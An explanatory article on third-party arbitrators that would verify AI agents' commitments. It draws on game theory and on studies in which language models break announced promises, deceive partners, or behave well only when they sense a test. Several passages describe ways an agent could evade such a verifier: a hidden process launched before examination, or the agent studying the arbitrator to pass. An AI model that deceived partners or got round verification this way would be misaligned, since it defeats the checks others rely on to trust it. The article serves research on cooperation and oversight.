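# Third-party arbitrators that verify commitments between advanced AI agents

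## What is an arbitrator that verifies commitments without enforcing them?

An arbitrator is a third party that examines AI agents before they close a deal and reports whether each of them means to keep its side. It does not enforce the deal, so it does not fine or shut down an agent that breaks it. The idea comes from research on how advanced AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own, for instance by negotiating, buying services or running software) might bargain with one another. It responds to an old problem in game theory, that two parties can both want an agreement and still fail to make it because neither has good reason to believe the other. In law, by contrast, an arbitrator decides a dispute that has already broken out.

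### The commitment problem

Take two agents, A and B, that run research programmes for rival companies. Each holds results that the other could use. Handing over real results costs the giver 1 unit of value, in lost lead, and brings the receiver 2. The agents exchange files at the same moment, and neither can tell until much later whether the file it got was real or padding. Sending real results counts as cooperating, and sending padding counts as defecting. If each agent starts with 1 unit, the payoffs come out as follows, A's first:

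| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, meaning that the agents play once and have no further dealings. If B sends real results, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B sends padding, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A 1 more whatever B does, so it is a dominant action. B faces the same payoffs, so two agents that each look after their own payoff will both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 each they would get by cooperating.

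If the agents can talk first and B promises to cooperate, A learns almost nothing, because B loses nothing by promising and would say the same thing if it planned to defect. The bigger problem is that A would make the same choice even if it believed the promise. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, A expects to earn 2p by cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p by defecting. Defecting therefore earns A 1 more on average for every value of p, including p = 1, when A is certain that B will cooperate.

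So A needs more than confidence in B. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of ways to get language models to cooperate, uses these same payoffs and lists several familiar arrangements that leave defection dominant. One is cheap talk, the non-binding conversation just described. Another lets one player bind itself first while the other watches. If B visibly binds itself to cooperate, A defects, gets 3 and leaves B with nothing.

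A conditional commitment would help. B commits to cooperate if A is going to cooperate too, and A can verify that B's commitment has this form. An agent that plans to defect then can't get the payoff of 3, because the other agent sees the plan and won't cooperate. Game theorists have worked this out for computer programs that read each other's source code before playing, and they call it program equilibrium. Agents that can't inspect each other this way need another source of that knowledge, and an arbitrator could provide it.

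Present-day models mostly defect in social dilemmas when told to maximise their own points. Tewolde and colleagues gave six language models this instruction in four one-shot dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, defected almost every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The average payoff was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The instruction probably explains much of this result, so I would not read the figure as a measure of the models' character.

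### Several powers and no law above them

People often face the commitment problem. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe a driver who blocks a car park while waiting for a space. The driver would happily let the queue pass if the other drivers could commit to not taking the space. When more is at stake, people rely on courts, reputation, and the expectation of meeting again. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) observe that people have cooperated throughout history without knowing one another's intentions, because contracts and the institutions behind them gave each side a reason to keep its commitments.

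Much of that still applies to the agents that companies deploy today. The law does not generally treat an agent as a person, but its owner may be liable for what it does, and the owner's fear of a lawsuit is a decent substitute for the agent's own trustworthiness. An arbitrator that verifies intentions would therefore add little to many ordinary deals between today's agents.

The argument for such an arbitrator rests on a harder setting, a "multipolar" world in which several AI systems hold comparable power, none has a decisive advantage, and no outside authority can impose law on all of them. Anni Leskelä considered this setting in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020). The nearest human parallel is the relation between states, and Leskelä draws on theories of international relations that trace recurrent war to the lack of any reliable way to commit to peace, even among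 states that would all prefer it. Rivals that cannot reliably commit also spend resources on arms races and forgo trades that would have benefited both.

Reputation is of limited help in such a world. Leskelä argues that if the stakes rise over time, most agents will be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later, so a clean record is weak evidence of how an agent will act when the stakes are high. An agent that might be able to wipe out its rivals also has fewer future dealings to protect. Splitting large decisions into many small ones might weaken this argument, because no single betrayal would gain much. Humans also share an evolutionary history that equipped them to read and trust one another. AI systems trained very differently from each other may lack such common ground, and Leskelä thinks humans could prove more credible to one another than AI systems do.

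Not everyone in the field treats commitment as central. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also starts from the view that commitments between AIs will not be fully credible, and it does not assume that the AIs can verify each other's source code. But its author doubts that this makes a qualitative difference to the most promising ways of preventing AI conflict, such as safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off.

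### Leskelä's proposal

Early writers on AI safety often pictured advanced systems as elegant and transparent, so that each could inspect the other's code and predict its behavior. Leskelä thinks this picture doesn't fit systems that emerge from large-scale training well, since they may be as messy inside as a brain. In her proposal, the agents cannot interpret one another, but a far more capable system, probably one with vastly more computing power, might be able to interpret them all. The agents pay for this system because they expect to gain from the deals it makes possible. It examines the parties to a proposed contract and reports on the intentions behind their commitments.

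An arbitrator's report gives other agents a model of how the examined agent will behave. Leskelä defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself. The model may be probabilistic ("will very likely comply") or conditional ("will comply if the others do"). Her example of a commitment mechanism is a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, which removes the option of swerving. An arbitrator, by contrast, leaves the agent's options unchanged and only informs the other agents, so an agent that meant to defect before the examination can still mean to defect after it.

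A system that can read intentions could in principle verify contracts of any kind, between agents of any design, whereas a commitment made with a steering wheel works in only one game. Leskelä wants an approach to commitment to have both kinds of generality. She also wants it to require few resources, and she sees the resources this proposal needs as a major weakness.

The arbitrator has to stay well above the competence of every agent it examines. If those agents keep improving themselves, it has to keep growing, and they have to keep paying. In the dilemma above, a successful deal raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 2, so neither would pay more than 1 unit for the verification that secures it. Leskelä is unsure whether the gains from trade would cover the bill, and she expects that they might shrink as the agents use up the most valuable deals. Her own reply is that a shortage of valuable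 deals could be good news. If bargaining still failed often, there would be plenty of surplus left to fund the arbitrator; if little surplus remains, the agents may already have settled into a fairly cooperative state. On that view they would need the arbitrator mainly during an unstable early period. The reply seems to me incomplete at best

, because many small deals could go on failing when each is worth less than the cost of verifying it.

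A central power could instead punish agents that break their contracts, as states do. Leskelä sets this aside because a world with such a power is no longer multipolar in any meaningful sense. She makes the point only briefly, but the reasoning is simple. A punisher deters only those it can hurt, so to deter every agent it must be able to overpower the strongest of them, and perhaps several acting together. A power that strong would end the balance between independent agents that the remedy was meant to address. She thinks a system that only verifies would still capture many of the benefits of a central overseer, since one main purpose of punishment is to uphold agreements that would otherwise collapse.

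The line between verifying commitments and enforcing them is less secure than it sounds. An arbitrator that is more capable than every other agent, and grows whenever they do, has much of what it would need to rule them. Leskelä expects that it would probably have no goals beyond its task, but everyone else's independence then depends on the assumption that its builders would succeed in making it that way.

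### Four kinds of third party

Several other third parties could help A and B and are easy to confuse with an arbitrator. The file exchange shows how they differ.

An *arbitrator* changes what the agents know. The payoffs in the table stay the same, and each agent can still take either action. If the arbitrator wrongly reports that B is sincere, nothing prevents A from getting a payoff of 0.

A *mediator*, in game theory, either recommends actions to agents or acts on behalf of those that delegate to it. Recommendations alone fail for the same reason as promises, because A still does better by ignoring them. Delegation can work if the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents when both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too and 1 by defecting on its own. If B does not delegate, the mediator defects for A, so A does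 exactly as well as if it had defected itself. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than defecting, and sometimes better. The mediator doesn't need to know either agent's intentions, but the agents do have to let it decide for them.

An *enforcer* penalises breaches or compels performance. A fine of more than 1 unit for sending padding would leave an agent worse off defecting than cooperating, whatever the other agent did. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call for commitment devices of this general sort for agents. Their examples include legal contracts, escrow (where an outsider holds the money until both sides have performed) and smart contracts (blockchain programs that make a payment once set conditions are met).

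An *action gate* allows an action only if it satisfies the contract, whatever the agent intends. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a travel agent's AI tries to send a client's passport to an unapproved address, and the gate blocks the transfer without any check of the AI's reasons.

Enforcers, action gates and arbitrators need different knowledge. An enforcer has to learn that a breach took place, and in the file exchange it might learn this long after the damage. An action gate has to recognise padding before the agent sends it. An arbitrator does not need to know either of these things, which is its main advantage for contracts whose breach is hard to observe or impossible to undo. But it has to predict what an agent will do by examining the agent itself, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably for a capable agent with a motive to deceive.

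### From concept to practice

Leskelä's arbitrator is a concept, and her post contains no formal model or experiment. As of October 2026, there is no sign that anyone has built such a system for advanced agents.

Newer work on agreements between agents mostly proposes something other than this kind of arbitrator. Chan and colleagues propose certification, in which someone verifies claims about an agent, such as which data it collects, which tools it can reach and how much autonomy it has. This is probably the closest to an arbitrator, but the claims concern how people have set the agent up, and an agent with good settings may still intend to break a particular promise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, lists smart contracts, records of past conduct, and cryptographic proofs of facts such as sufficient funds. It also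 recommends that contracts name arbitrators, in the legal sense of people who settle disputes afterwards, and notes that they work only at human speed. None of these controls involves judging what an agent intends.

The registries that agents use to find each other have the same gap. Under the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a communication standard, each agent publishes a card that describes its skills. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, classes these cards as claims that agents make about themselves. A blockchain registry such as ERC-8004 can preserve the claims and attach a reputation to them, but it cannot establish that they are accurate. Attempts to make reputation practical often bring back a trusted authority.

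Ciliberto and colleagues go further in their October 2026 framework, holding that contracts between agents should not require knowledge of intentions. They designed their system not to inspect the agent's internals, so that its guarantees would hold even for a malicious agent, provided that the contract's terms and the system's model of the outside world are sound.

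## How would it judge a commitment, and how accurate must it be?

An arbitrator cannot block a breach as an action gate can, so its usefulness depends on how well it predicts what an agent will do. Leskelä leaves the details of the examination open, but the idea implies that the parties would state a contract, submit to examination, receive the arbitrator's report and then decide whether to go ahead.

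### The examination

A contract has to be precise enough for someone to judge. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard form from the theory of software agents, in which one party owes another an action within a set time once some condition holds, unless something releases it from the obligation. In the file exchange from the previous section, B might owe A its real results at noon on Friday if the arbitrator has accepted both agents, unless A calls off the deal first.

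Both agents then let the arbitrator examine them. The access they give (to their weights, their training records, or just a channel for questions) limits what it can learn. The arbitrator judges whether each agent will do what it promised if the deal goes ahead. Without that condition, the judgment would be circular, because each agent's promise depends on the other's. To predict whether B will cooperate, the arbitrator would first need to know what it was going to report about A, and vice versa.

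The arbitrator can report a verdict (accepted or rejected) or a probability. A probability lets each party decide how much risk to take, whereas a verdict applies one standard of caution to everybody. If the arbitrator thinks B is 80% likely to comply, a partner with little to lose might sensibly go ahead, but a partner staking its survival should not, and "accepted" would mislead the second partner. For probabilities to be useful in this way, they have to be calibrated, meaning that agents rated at 80% comply about 80% of the time.

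After the arbitrator accepts or rejects the two agents, they can still choose whether to deal with each other.

### What "intention" could mean for an AI

The arbitrator is supposed to report on intentions, but researchers have no agreed definition of intention for AI systems. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a standard textbook on multiagent systems calls trying to define it formally the road to hell. The paper also repeats the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between intending to do something in future, acting with some further aim, and doing something intentionally. The arbitrator needs the first sense, which definitions written for completed acts may not suit. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) requires an agent to have acted before it can intend a result, so someone who only plans to buy a lottery ticket does not yet intend to win. By that standard,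 an agent examined on Thursday has no intention about Friday's exchange.

One workable reading of an intention is a present goal that the agent has settled on. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives Cohen and Levesque's classic 1990 formula, "choice with commitment". Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test for goals in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, if a system changes its behaviour once someone else has secured an outcome, the system had been acting to bring that outcome about. In an example from *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells them to call an ambulance. If GPT-4 gives different advice on hearing that an ambulance is already on its way, it intended the user to call one. The formal definition assumes that the system acts on a causal model of its surroundings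 in a robustly optimal way, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models do.

The arbitrator could also leave goals aside and predict whether B will send real results under these conditions. The two readings can give different answers for the same agent. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play repeated games in which each model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then acted. When models broke their announcements, their private plans had usually said they would, and where breaking was most common, this was true in over 90% of cases. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game in which someone must make a sacrifice or everybody loses, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements in advance. An arbitrator that read the plans would have caught nearly all the deception in some games, but almost none of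 GPT-5.2's in that one. The plans were also just text that the models produced, and may not reflect what drove their choices.

Under Leskelä's definition of commitment ability, the arbitrator succeeds if others' model of the agent comes to match the agent's model of itself. An agent that is honestly wrong about itself would pass, and Leskelä asks only that such mistakes be rare enough not to disturb bargaining. Such mistakes may be common in current systems. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of one-shot games, found that models deviated from publicly announced actions in about 56.6% of scenarios, and that most of the models did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise, though they may still have known it.

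A's payoff depends on what B does, whatever B believed about itself beforehand. It is therefore more useful to define a *sincere agent* as one that will keep the commitment if the deal goes ahead than as one that only intends to keep it.

### How a well-meaning agent can still fail

The simplest failure is a promise that the agent has no means of keeping. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way of running again until the user writes. Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests of this sort to four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 8 to 14 billion parameters. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of responses, either by promising something impossible or by claiming to have done it already. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, although it also labelled the responses. An arbitrator could catch these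 failures by comparing the promise with the agent's tools and running schedule, without having to infer the agent's intentions.

An agent can also change after the arbitrator examines it. Experience alone may change its behavior. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and more than 33% by the fifth, perhaps because it had learned that others would volunteer. Self-modification could change an agent much more than experience does.

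An owner may replace the underlying model while keeping the agent's name, memory and contracts. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same persona, memories and rules, then put them in workplace scenarios where someone pressed them to break a policy. Before each scenario, they asked the agent how it would handle such a conflict. Every model said in every run that it was strongly committed to the policy, but under pressure the three complied with it in 93.8%, 94.5% and 97.1% of runs. Swapping one model for another changed compliance significantly in two of the three pairings, by 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points, while reloading the same model did not.

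These shifts are small, and the smaller one is barely statistically significant. The uniform answers matter more for an arbitrator, because asking the agents about their commitment could not distinguish the models and so could not have revealed that a successor would behave differently. A question about the particular scenario might have done better, but Kang and colleagues did not try one. The shared persona and memories did not reliably preserve the old conduct either. They raised compliance by 5.8 points in one model and had no measurable effect in the other two.

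The hardest case is a process that the agent started before the examination. Suppose B launches a separate program that will replace its results with padding on Friday, and then has no further plan to cheat. Examining B after the launch could reveal nothing wrong. Leskelä acknowledges this gap in her definition, since an agent can describe itself accurately to others while leaving out processes it started earlier. She thinks requiring agents to disclose all relevant context would be impossibly strict, because even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs could matter.

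Contracts can address some of these failures. B could promise not to modify itself before Friday, or to bind any successor, and the arbitrator would then check that promise too. A reader of Leskelä's post suggested that an agent commit to using one neural network for the deal, for instance through a blockchain, so that other parties need only verify that network's behaviour. This would solve the modification problem for the length of the deal, provided someone can show that the verified network is the one actually running.

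### Simulating an opportunity to betray

In a comment, another reader proposed a way to test agents that nobody can interpret. Two neural networks of roughly human ability give each other access to their code. Neither can find a plan for betrayal by looking at the other's internals, but each can run a copy of the other in invented situations, including some where the copy would benefit from betrayal, and see what it does. In the reader's version, the agents test each other directly, but an arbitrator could run the same test for them so that neither has to hand its code to a rival.

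In the file exchange, the arbitrator might run a copy of B through hundreds of versions of the deal, with different partners and stakes, and count how often the copy sends padding. If it never does so in 300 independent runs, the arbitrator can be about 95% confident that it defects in fewer than 1% of such runs, because an agent that defected 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of showing no defections in 300 runs.

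That confidence extends only to situations like the simulated ones. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in *When Agents Lie*, kept every announcement in one game and broke 61.9% of them in another, so good conduct in a loosely similar game would be weak evidence. An agent that can recognise a simulation is a worse problem, since it can behave well in all 300 runs and then defect when the commitment is real. As a partial check, based on the test for goals, the arbitrator can tell the copy that it has already been accepted and that the decision is final. If the copy then switches to padding, it was probably cooperating in order to pass. This works only if the copy believes the arbitrator.

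Game theorists have studied a simpler version of this idea. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can pay to simulate another and learn exactly what the other will do. The follow-up, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), uses a game in which Alice decides whether to trust a robot that Bob has supplied. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100.

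Perfect simulation does not eliminate betrayal in this game. In equilibrium, Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts without simulating, and Bob sometimes supplies a robot that defects. If Bob never did, Alice would have no reason to simulate, and once she stopped, defection would become profitable. Suppose that Alice gets 0 if she walks away, loses 1 whenever she runs a simulation, and loses 100 if she trusts a robot that defects. She is then indifferent between simulating and trusting without a simulation when the robot defects 1% of the time. A contract that made examination compulsory would remove this weakness. There is another weakness if the robot decides by a random draw that Alice can't predict, because she can then learn at most the odds of defection from a simulation.

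### Checking before the act and checking after it

Inspection and simulation check a commitment before the agent acts, while courts and auditors mostly check afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that can be checked afterwards, which they call ex post verifiable because anyone who observes the game can detect a deviation. They think outside enforcement nearly requires this property. In their view, it is harder to prove in advance that a representative acts on the goals its owner has declared, and doing so seems to require a great deal of transparency into how the representative makes decisions.

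In the file exchange, A would discover padding only after losing its unit, and without an enforcer B may lose no more than its reputation. The later check would still help show how often the arbitrator is wrong. But where a breach is hard to observe, the arbitrator's mistakes will be too.

To trust the report, A also has to trust that the arbitrator works, meaning that nobody has biased it and B has not fooled it, and that the arbitrator's question captures the promise A cares about. Suppose the contract says "real results", and B intends to send real results from a line of research it abandoned years ago. A flawless arbitrator would report B as sincere, and A would receive genuine files that it cannot use. People can build trust in the arbitrator by testing it on agents whose later conduct they already know. These tests don't show whether a contract is well worded, so for that A has to rely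 on its own understanding of the trade and of how a partner might follow the wording of a contract without honoring its purpose.

### How accurate the verdict must be

*Precommitments*, an essay on binding promises, retells a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a stranger dying in the desert and offers a lift to town for $1,000 on arrival. The driver reads faces infallibly, so he takes only a passenger who will pay. A perfect arbitrator would judge agents' commitments just as reliably. The essay also uses David Gauthier's term "translucent" for agents whose disposition others can judge better than by guessing but not with certainty. An arbitrator will make mistakes about translucent agents, and how many the parties can tolerate depends on the stakes of the deal.

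Suppose an arbitrator examines 100 agents, 30 of which are sincere. It accepts 90% of the sincere agents, which makes 27. Its false acceptance rate is 20%, so it also accepts 14 of the 70 insincere ones. Of the 41 agents it accepts, 14 will defect, or about 34%. That is well above the 20% false acceptance rate because most of the agents examined were insincere.

Whether 66% is good enough depends on what A stands to gain and lose. In the file exchange, if A complies, a sincere partner leaves it 1 unit better off than no deal would, and a defector leaves it 1 unit worse off. Because the gain and loss are equal, A should go ahead if its partner is at least 50% likely to be sincere. At 66%, A gains about 0.32 units per deal on average. If it dealt with unexamined agents, of whom only 30% are sincere, it would lose an average of 0.4 units per deal. The arbitrator could be much less accurate and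 still be useful. A would break even if the arbitrator accepted 27 defectors along with the 27 sincere agents, a false acceptance rate of 27/70, or about 39%.

If A would lose 99 times as much from a betrayal as it would gain from a successful deal, as it might when giving up a defence rather than a file, it needs to be 99% sure of its partner. The arbitrator can therefore accept at most one insincere agent for every 99 sincere ones, so its false acceptance rate has to fall below about 0.4%.

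In general, let s be the share of examined agents that are sincere, t the share of sincere agents that the arbitrator accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. Let G be the gain from a deal that both sides keep and L the loss from being betrayed, both measured against having no deal. The probability that an accepted agent is sincere is

q = st / (st + (1 − s)f).

The deal is worth making if qG is at least (1 − q)L, which means that q must be at least L / (G + L). Solving for the false acceptance rate gives

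f ≤ stG / ((1 − s)L).

With t fixed at 90%, the highest tolerable false acceptance rates are as follows.

| Share of agents that are sincere | Betrayal costs 1 × the gain | 9 × the gain | 99 × the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 39% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| 80% | no arbitrator needed | 40% | 3.6% |

The mix of sincere and insincere applicants matters about as much as the quality of the arbitrator, and it will depend on who chooses to apply. Rejecting sincere agents does less harm than accepting insincere ones. In the 99-to-1 case, accepting every sincere agent instead of 90% of them would raise the tolerable false acceptance rate only from 0.39% to 0.43%. An arbitrator for dangerous deals should therefore reject many sincere agents if necessary to keep insincere ones out.

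Even showing that an arbitrator meets the 0.4% standard would take a lot of work. By the same reasoning as for the simulated runs, the arbitrator would have to examine about 750 agents known to be insincere and accept none of them. The accuracy of existing methods for auditing models has been measured only on far easier tasks.

Agents that mean to comply but fail also limit how confident an arbitrator can be. If 3% of the agents that mean to comply fail to do so, an arbitrator that only reads intentions, even perfectly, can offer at most 97% confidence, which is too little for the 99-to-1 deal. The most compliant model that Kang and colleagues tested complied about 97% of the time. Agreements that depend on more partners require more confidence in each one. If A needs five partners to comply and each is independently 66% likely to, all five will comply only about 12% of the time. To be 99%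 sure of all five, A would need about 99.8% confidence in each.

All these figures are based on a fixed false acceptance rate, but an agent that wants to cheat has every reason to study the arbitrator. If it finds a way to pass, it can pass every time, and so can its copies and anyone it sells the method to. An arbitrator that wrongly accepted 0.4% of insincere agents last year might accept most of them this year.

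## Can verification support cooperation if nobody punishes defectors?

Leskelä's arbitrator imposes no penalties, but an agent that plans to defect can still lose by it. If the arbitrator rejects B before the file exchange, A refuses to share its results, which leaves B with 1 instead of the 3 it hoped for or the 2 it could have had as a sincere partner. If B fools the arbitrator, it gets 3, and in a one-shot deal it faces no later consequences for defecting.

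"Nobody punishes defectors" can mean that the arbitrator doesn't punish them, which is true by design, or that they suffer no consequences at all, which is a much stronger claim. Game theorists have built several models of cooperation without a central enforcer. In each, defecting or lying still has bad consequences for the player who does it, whether through the other player's response, the loss of future trade, or war.

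### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If A and B both submit this program for the file exchange, the texts match and each agent gets 2. If B submits anything else, the texts differ, A's program sends padding, and B gets at most 1. Neither agent can gain by switching programs, so the pair is an equilibrium, even though the agents meet only once and no outsider fines anyone.

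The punishment is built into A's program. Tennenholtz extends the method to games with any number of players, in which every program checks all the others. If one player's program differs, the others choose actions that hold that player to its minimax payoff, the most it can get when the others act to minimize its payoff. In the file exchange, this is 1. He proves that any outcome that gives every player at least its minimax payoff can be reached in equilibrium, as long as the players choose their actions independently.

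*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) replaces programs with "commitment devices", meaning anything that acts for a player and responds to the other player's device. Its example is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, so it benefits both spouses to hire one. The devices are voluntary, since either spouse can decline to hire a lawyer and play the original game.

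Commitment devices also let players coordinate their choices instead of choosing independently. An earlier version of the paper, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, describes two firms deciding whether to enter a market. If both enter, each gets 1; if only one enters, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. With Tennenholtz's programs, the firms can get at most about 2.8 each on equal terms, because they sometimes both enter or both stay out. With commitment devices, they can average 5 each by drawing lots to decide who enters. Each device supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines the winner. As long as one firm picks its number at random, the other cannot bias the draw.

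Conditional commitments can also be impossible to satisfy together. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment device respond only to the other device, not to the action the other device chooses. A contract with the term "B owes its results if the arbitrator has accepted both agents" avoids the problem similarly, because the condition refers to a report that both agents already have.

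### What a report can replace

An arbitrator can read agents that can't read each other, and it may do so better than Tennenholtz's program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls that program's equilibria "very brittle". One extra space in B's program would make the texts differ and end cooperation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) suggests a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent would do against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. An arbitrator that predicts behavior would likewise treat two agents the same if they behave the same, even if their code differs.

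But the arbitrator's report does not determine what the agents do next. In Tennenholtz's game, the submitted program makes the choice, and a player cannot read the other program and then change its own. In the file exchange, A still has a choice after the report, and padding gives it a higher payoff even if it is certain that B will cooperate. If A chooses by payoff alone, a perfect arbitrator foresees that A will pad and rejects A. If all agents choose this way, the arbitrator rejects them all and no exchange takes place.

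Verification can identify sincere agents, but something else has to make them sincere. An agent might bind itself before the examination, for instance by modifying itself or handing the deal to a fixed program. It might also care about keeping promises. Leskelä suggests that some agents could come to value transparency for its own sake, or keep commitments because of their moral values or decision theory. She adds that such traits alone would not make an agent credible to others. An arbitrator could provide that credibility.

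A sufficiently accurate arbitrator also gives agents a reason to become sincere. Suppose an agent can choose its disposition before the examination, and the arbitrator accepts 90% of sincere agents and 20% of insincere ones, as in the previous section's example. If the partner is certain to be sincere, a sincere agent gains 1 unit from a completed deal, compared with no deal, and an insincere agent gains 2. Given the chance of rejection, the sincere agent's expected gain is 0.9 units and the insincere agent's is 0.4.

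If only 66% of accepted partners are sincere, sincerity's advantage nearly disappears. The sincere agent gains 1 from each sincere partner and loses 1 to each insincere one, so it expects about 0.29. The insincere agent gains 2 from each sincere partner and loses nothing to the others, so it expects about 0.26. If the false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 25%, the insincere agent would expect more than the sincere one. More agents would then choose insincerity, which would reduce the sincere agent's expected gain further.

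Kalai and colleagues leave open what commitment devices can achieve when the other player cannot fully observe them, which is roughly the situation of agents relying on a fallible report. They cite earlier work by Katz and Shapiro, who argued that unobserved delegation could not really change the equilibrium of a game, and by Fershtman and Kalai, who found that it could change payoffs drastically if only certain equilibria are considered.

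### The law merchant

Agents that would cheat a partner in a single deal may behave honestly if they expect to trade again. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how a judge without police powers could sustain honest trade. The model draws on the law merchant, the commercial law of medieval Europe, and on the Champagne fairs of the 12th and 13th centuries. A merchant at a fair could cheat a stranger and leave before anyone noticed, and no state would pursue him.

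In the model, two honest traders earn 1 each and two cheats earn nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. No two traders ever meet twice, and nobody sees what happens in other people's deals. Without an institution, everyone cheats every time. If the traders all knew one another's history they could shun the cheats, but in a large community it would cost too much to keep everyone informed. The judge supplies just enough information, in six steps:

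1. Before trading, each trader can pay a fee Q to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two traders trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim who paid for the query can appeal to the judge, at a cost C.
4. The judge, who in the basic model is honest and never mistaken, awards damages J if the plaintiff was honest and the partner cheated.
5. The cheat can pay, at a cost K that may exceed J because some value is lost in the transfer, or refuse at no cost.
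6. The judge permanently records any judgment that remains unpaid.

Traders deal honestly only if both have made the query and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise they play "cheat", which Milgrom and colleagues interpret as a refusal to trade. This pattern is an equilibrium if

α − 1 ≤ K ≤ (1 − Q)δ / (1 − δ) and J ≥ C,

where δ is the value of a payoff in the next deal relative to the same payoff now. The cost of paying a judgment has to be at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, or a trader would cheat and then pay. It also can't exceed the value of all future honest trade, or the cheat would refuse to pay and accept exclusion. And the damages have to cover the cost of an appeal, because otherwise victims would stay silent.

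In the most demanding of their numerical examples, cheating earns 7 and honesty earns 1, the query costs a third of an honest profit, an appeal costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. The cheat must therefore pay 6 for the victim to recover the 3 spent on the appeal. At δ = 0.9, future trade is worth ⅔ × 9 = 6, so paying is just worthwhile. At δ = 0.8, it is worth only about 2.7, so the cheat would refuse to pay and honest trade would collapse.

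The other traders punish defectors by refusing to trade with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, who then earns nothing from trade. Traders have a selfish reason to query a partner's record, since a trader who doesn't can't appeal and can expect the partner to cheat. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so nobody appeals or pays damages, and the only running cost is the query fee.

A judge could threaten to report a false debt unless a trader pays. Milgrom and colleagues find an equilibrium in which traders refuse to pay, because anyone who pays once expects the same demand in every later deal. They think it would be harder to stop judges from taking bribes to hide real debts.

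The model shows that such a system could work, but it is weaker evidence that one did. In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens calls the usual story a myth and argues that medieval merchants had little need for a specialised law. Even in the account given by Milgrom and colleagues, the fairs controlled who could enter and jailed merchants caught cheating, so traders still faced the threat of force. Milgrom and colleagues think the main benefit of states later taking over enforcement was lower cost, because traders don't have to make the query when a court can seize property.

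Unlike the medieval judge, who rules on what happened in a past deal, Leskelä's arbitrator judges what an agent will do next. An agent that defected last month but has since become sincere would pass an examination of its present intentions without being penalized for the earlier betrayal. For reputation to deter betrayal, someone also has to record breaches.

If the arbitrator kept that record itself, and every agent relied on it, a bad report would shut an agent out of all trade. That could hurt the agent more than a fine, even though the arbitrator had only published information.

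### Reputation when the stakes rise

In the law merchant model, every deal is the same size, so a trader who is honest today has the same reasons to be honest tomorrow. Higher stakes would change those reasons, so Leskelä doubts that honesty in small deals predicts honesty in large ones.

A reader of her post replied that the problem limits itself. If honesty at low stakes is weak evidence, it earns little trust, so fewer insincere agents will bother to imitate it. A clean record then becomes stronger evidence, until the two effects balance.

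Suppose 30% of agents are sincere whatever the stakes. If all the others imitate them, only 30% of agents with clean records are sincere, so a clean record is no evidence of sincerity. If only a tenth of the others imitate them, the figure rises to about 81%. The reply is therefore right about the direction of the effect.

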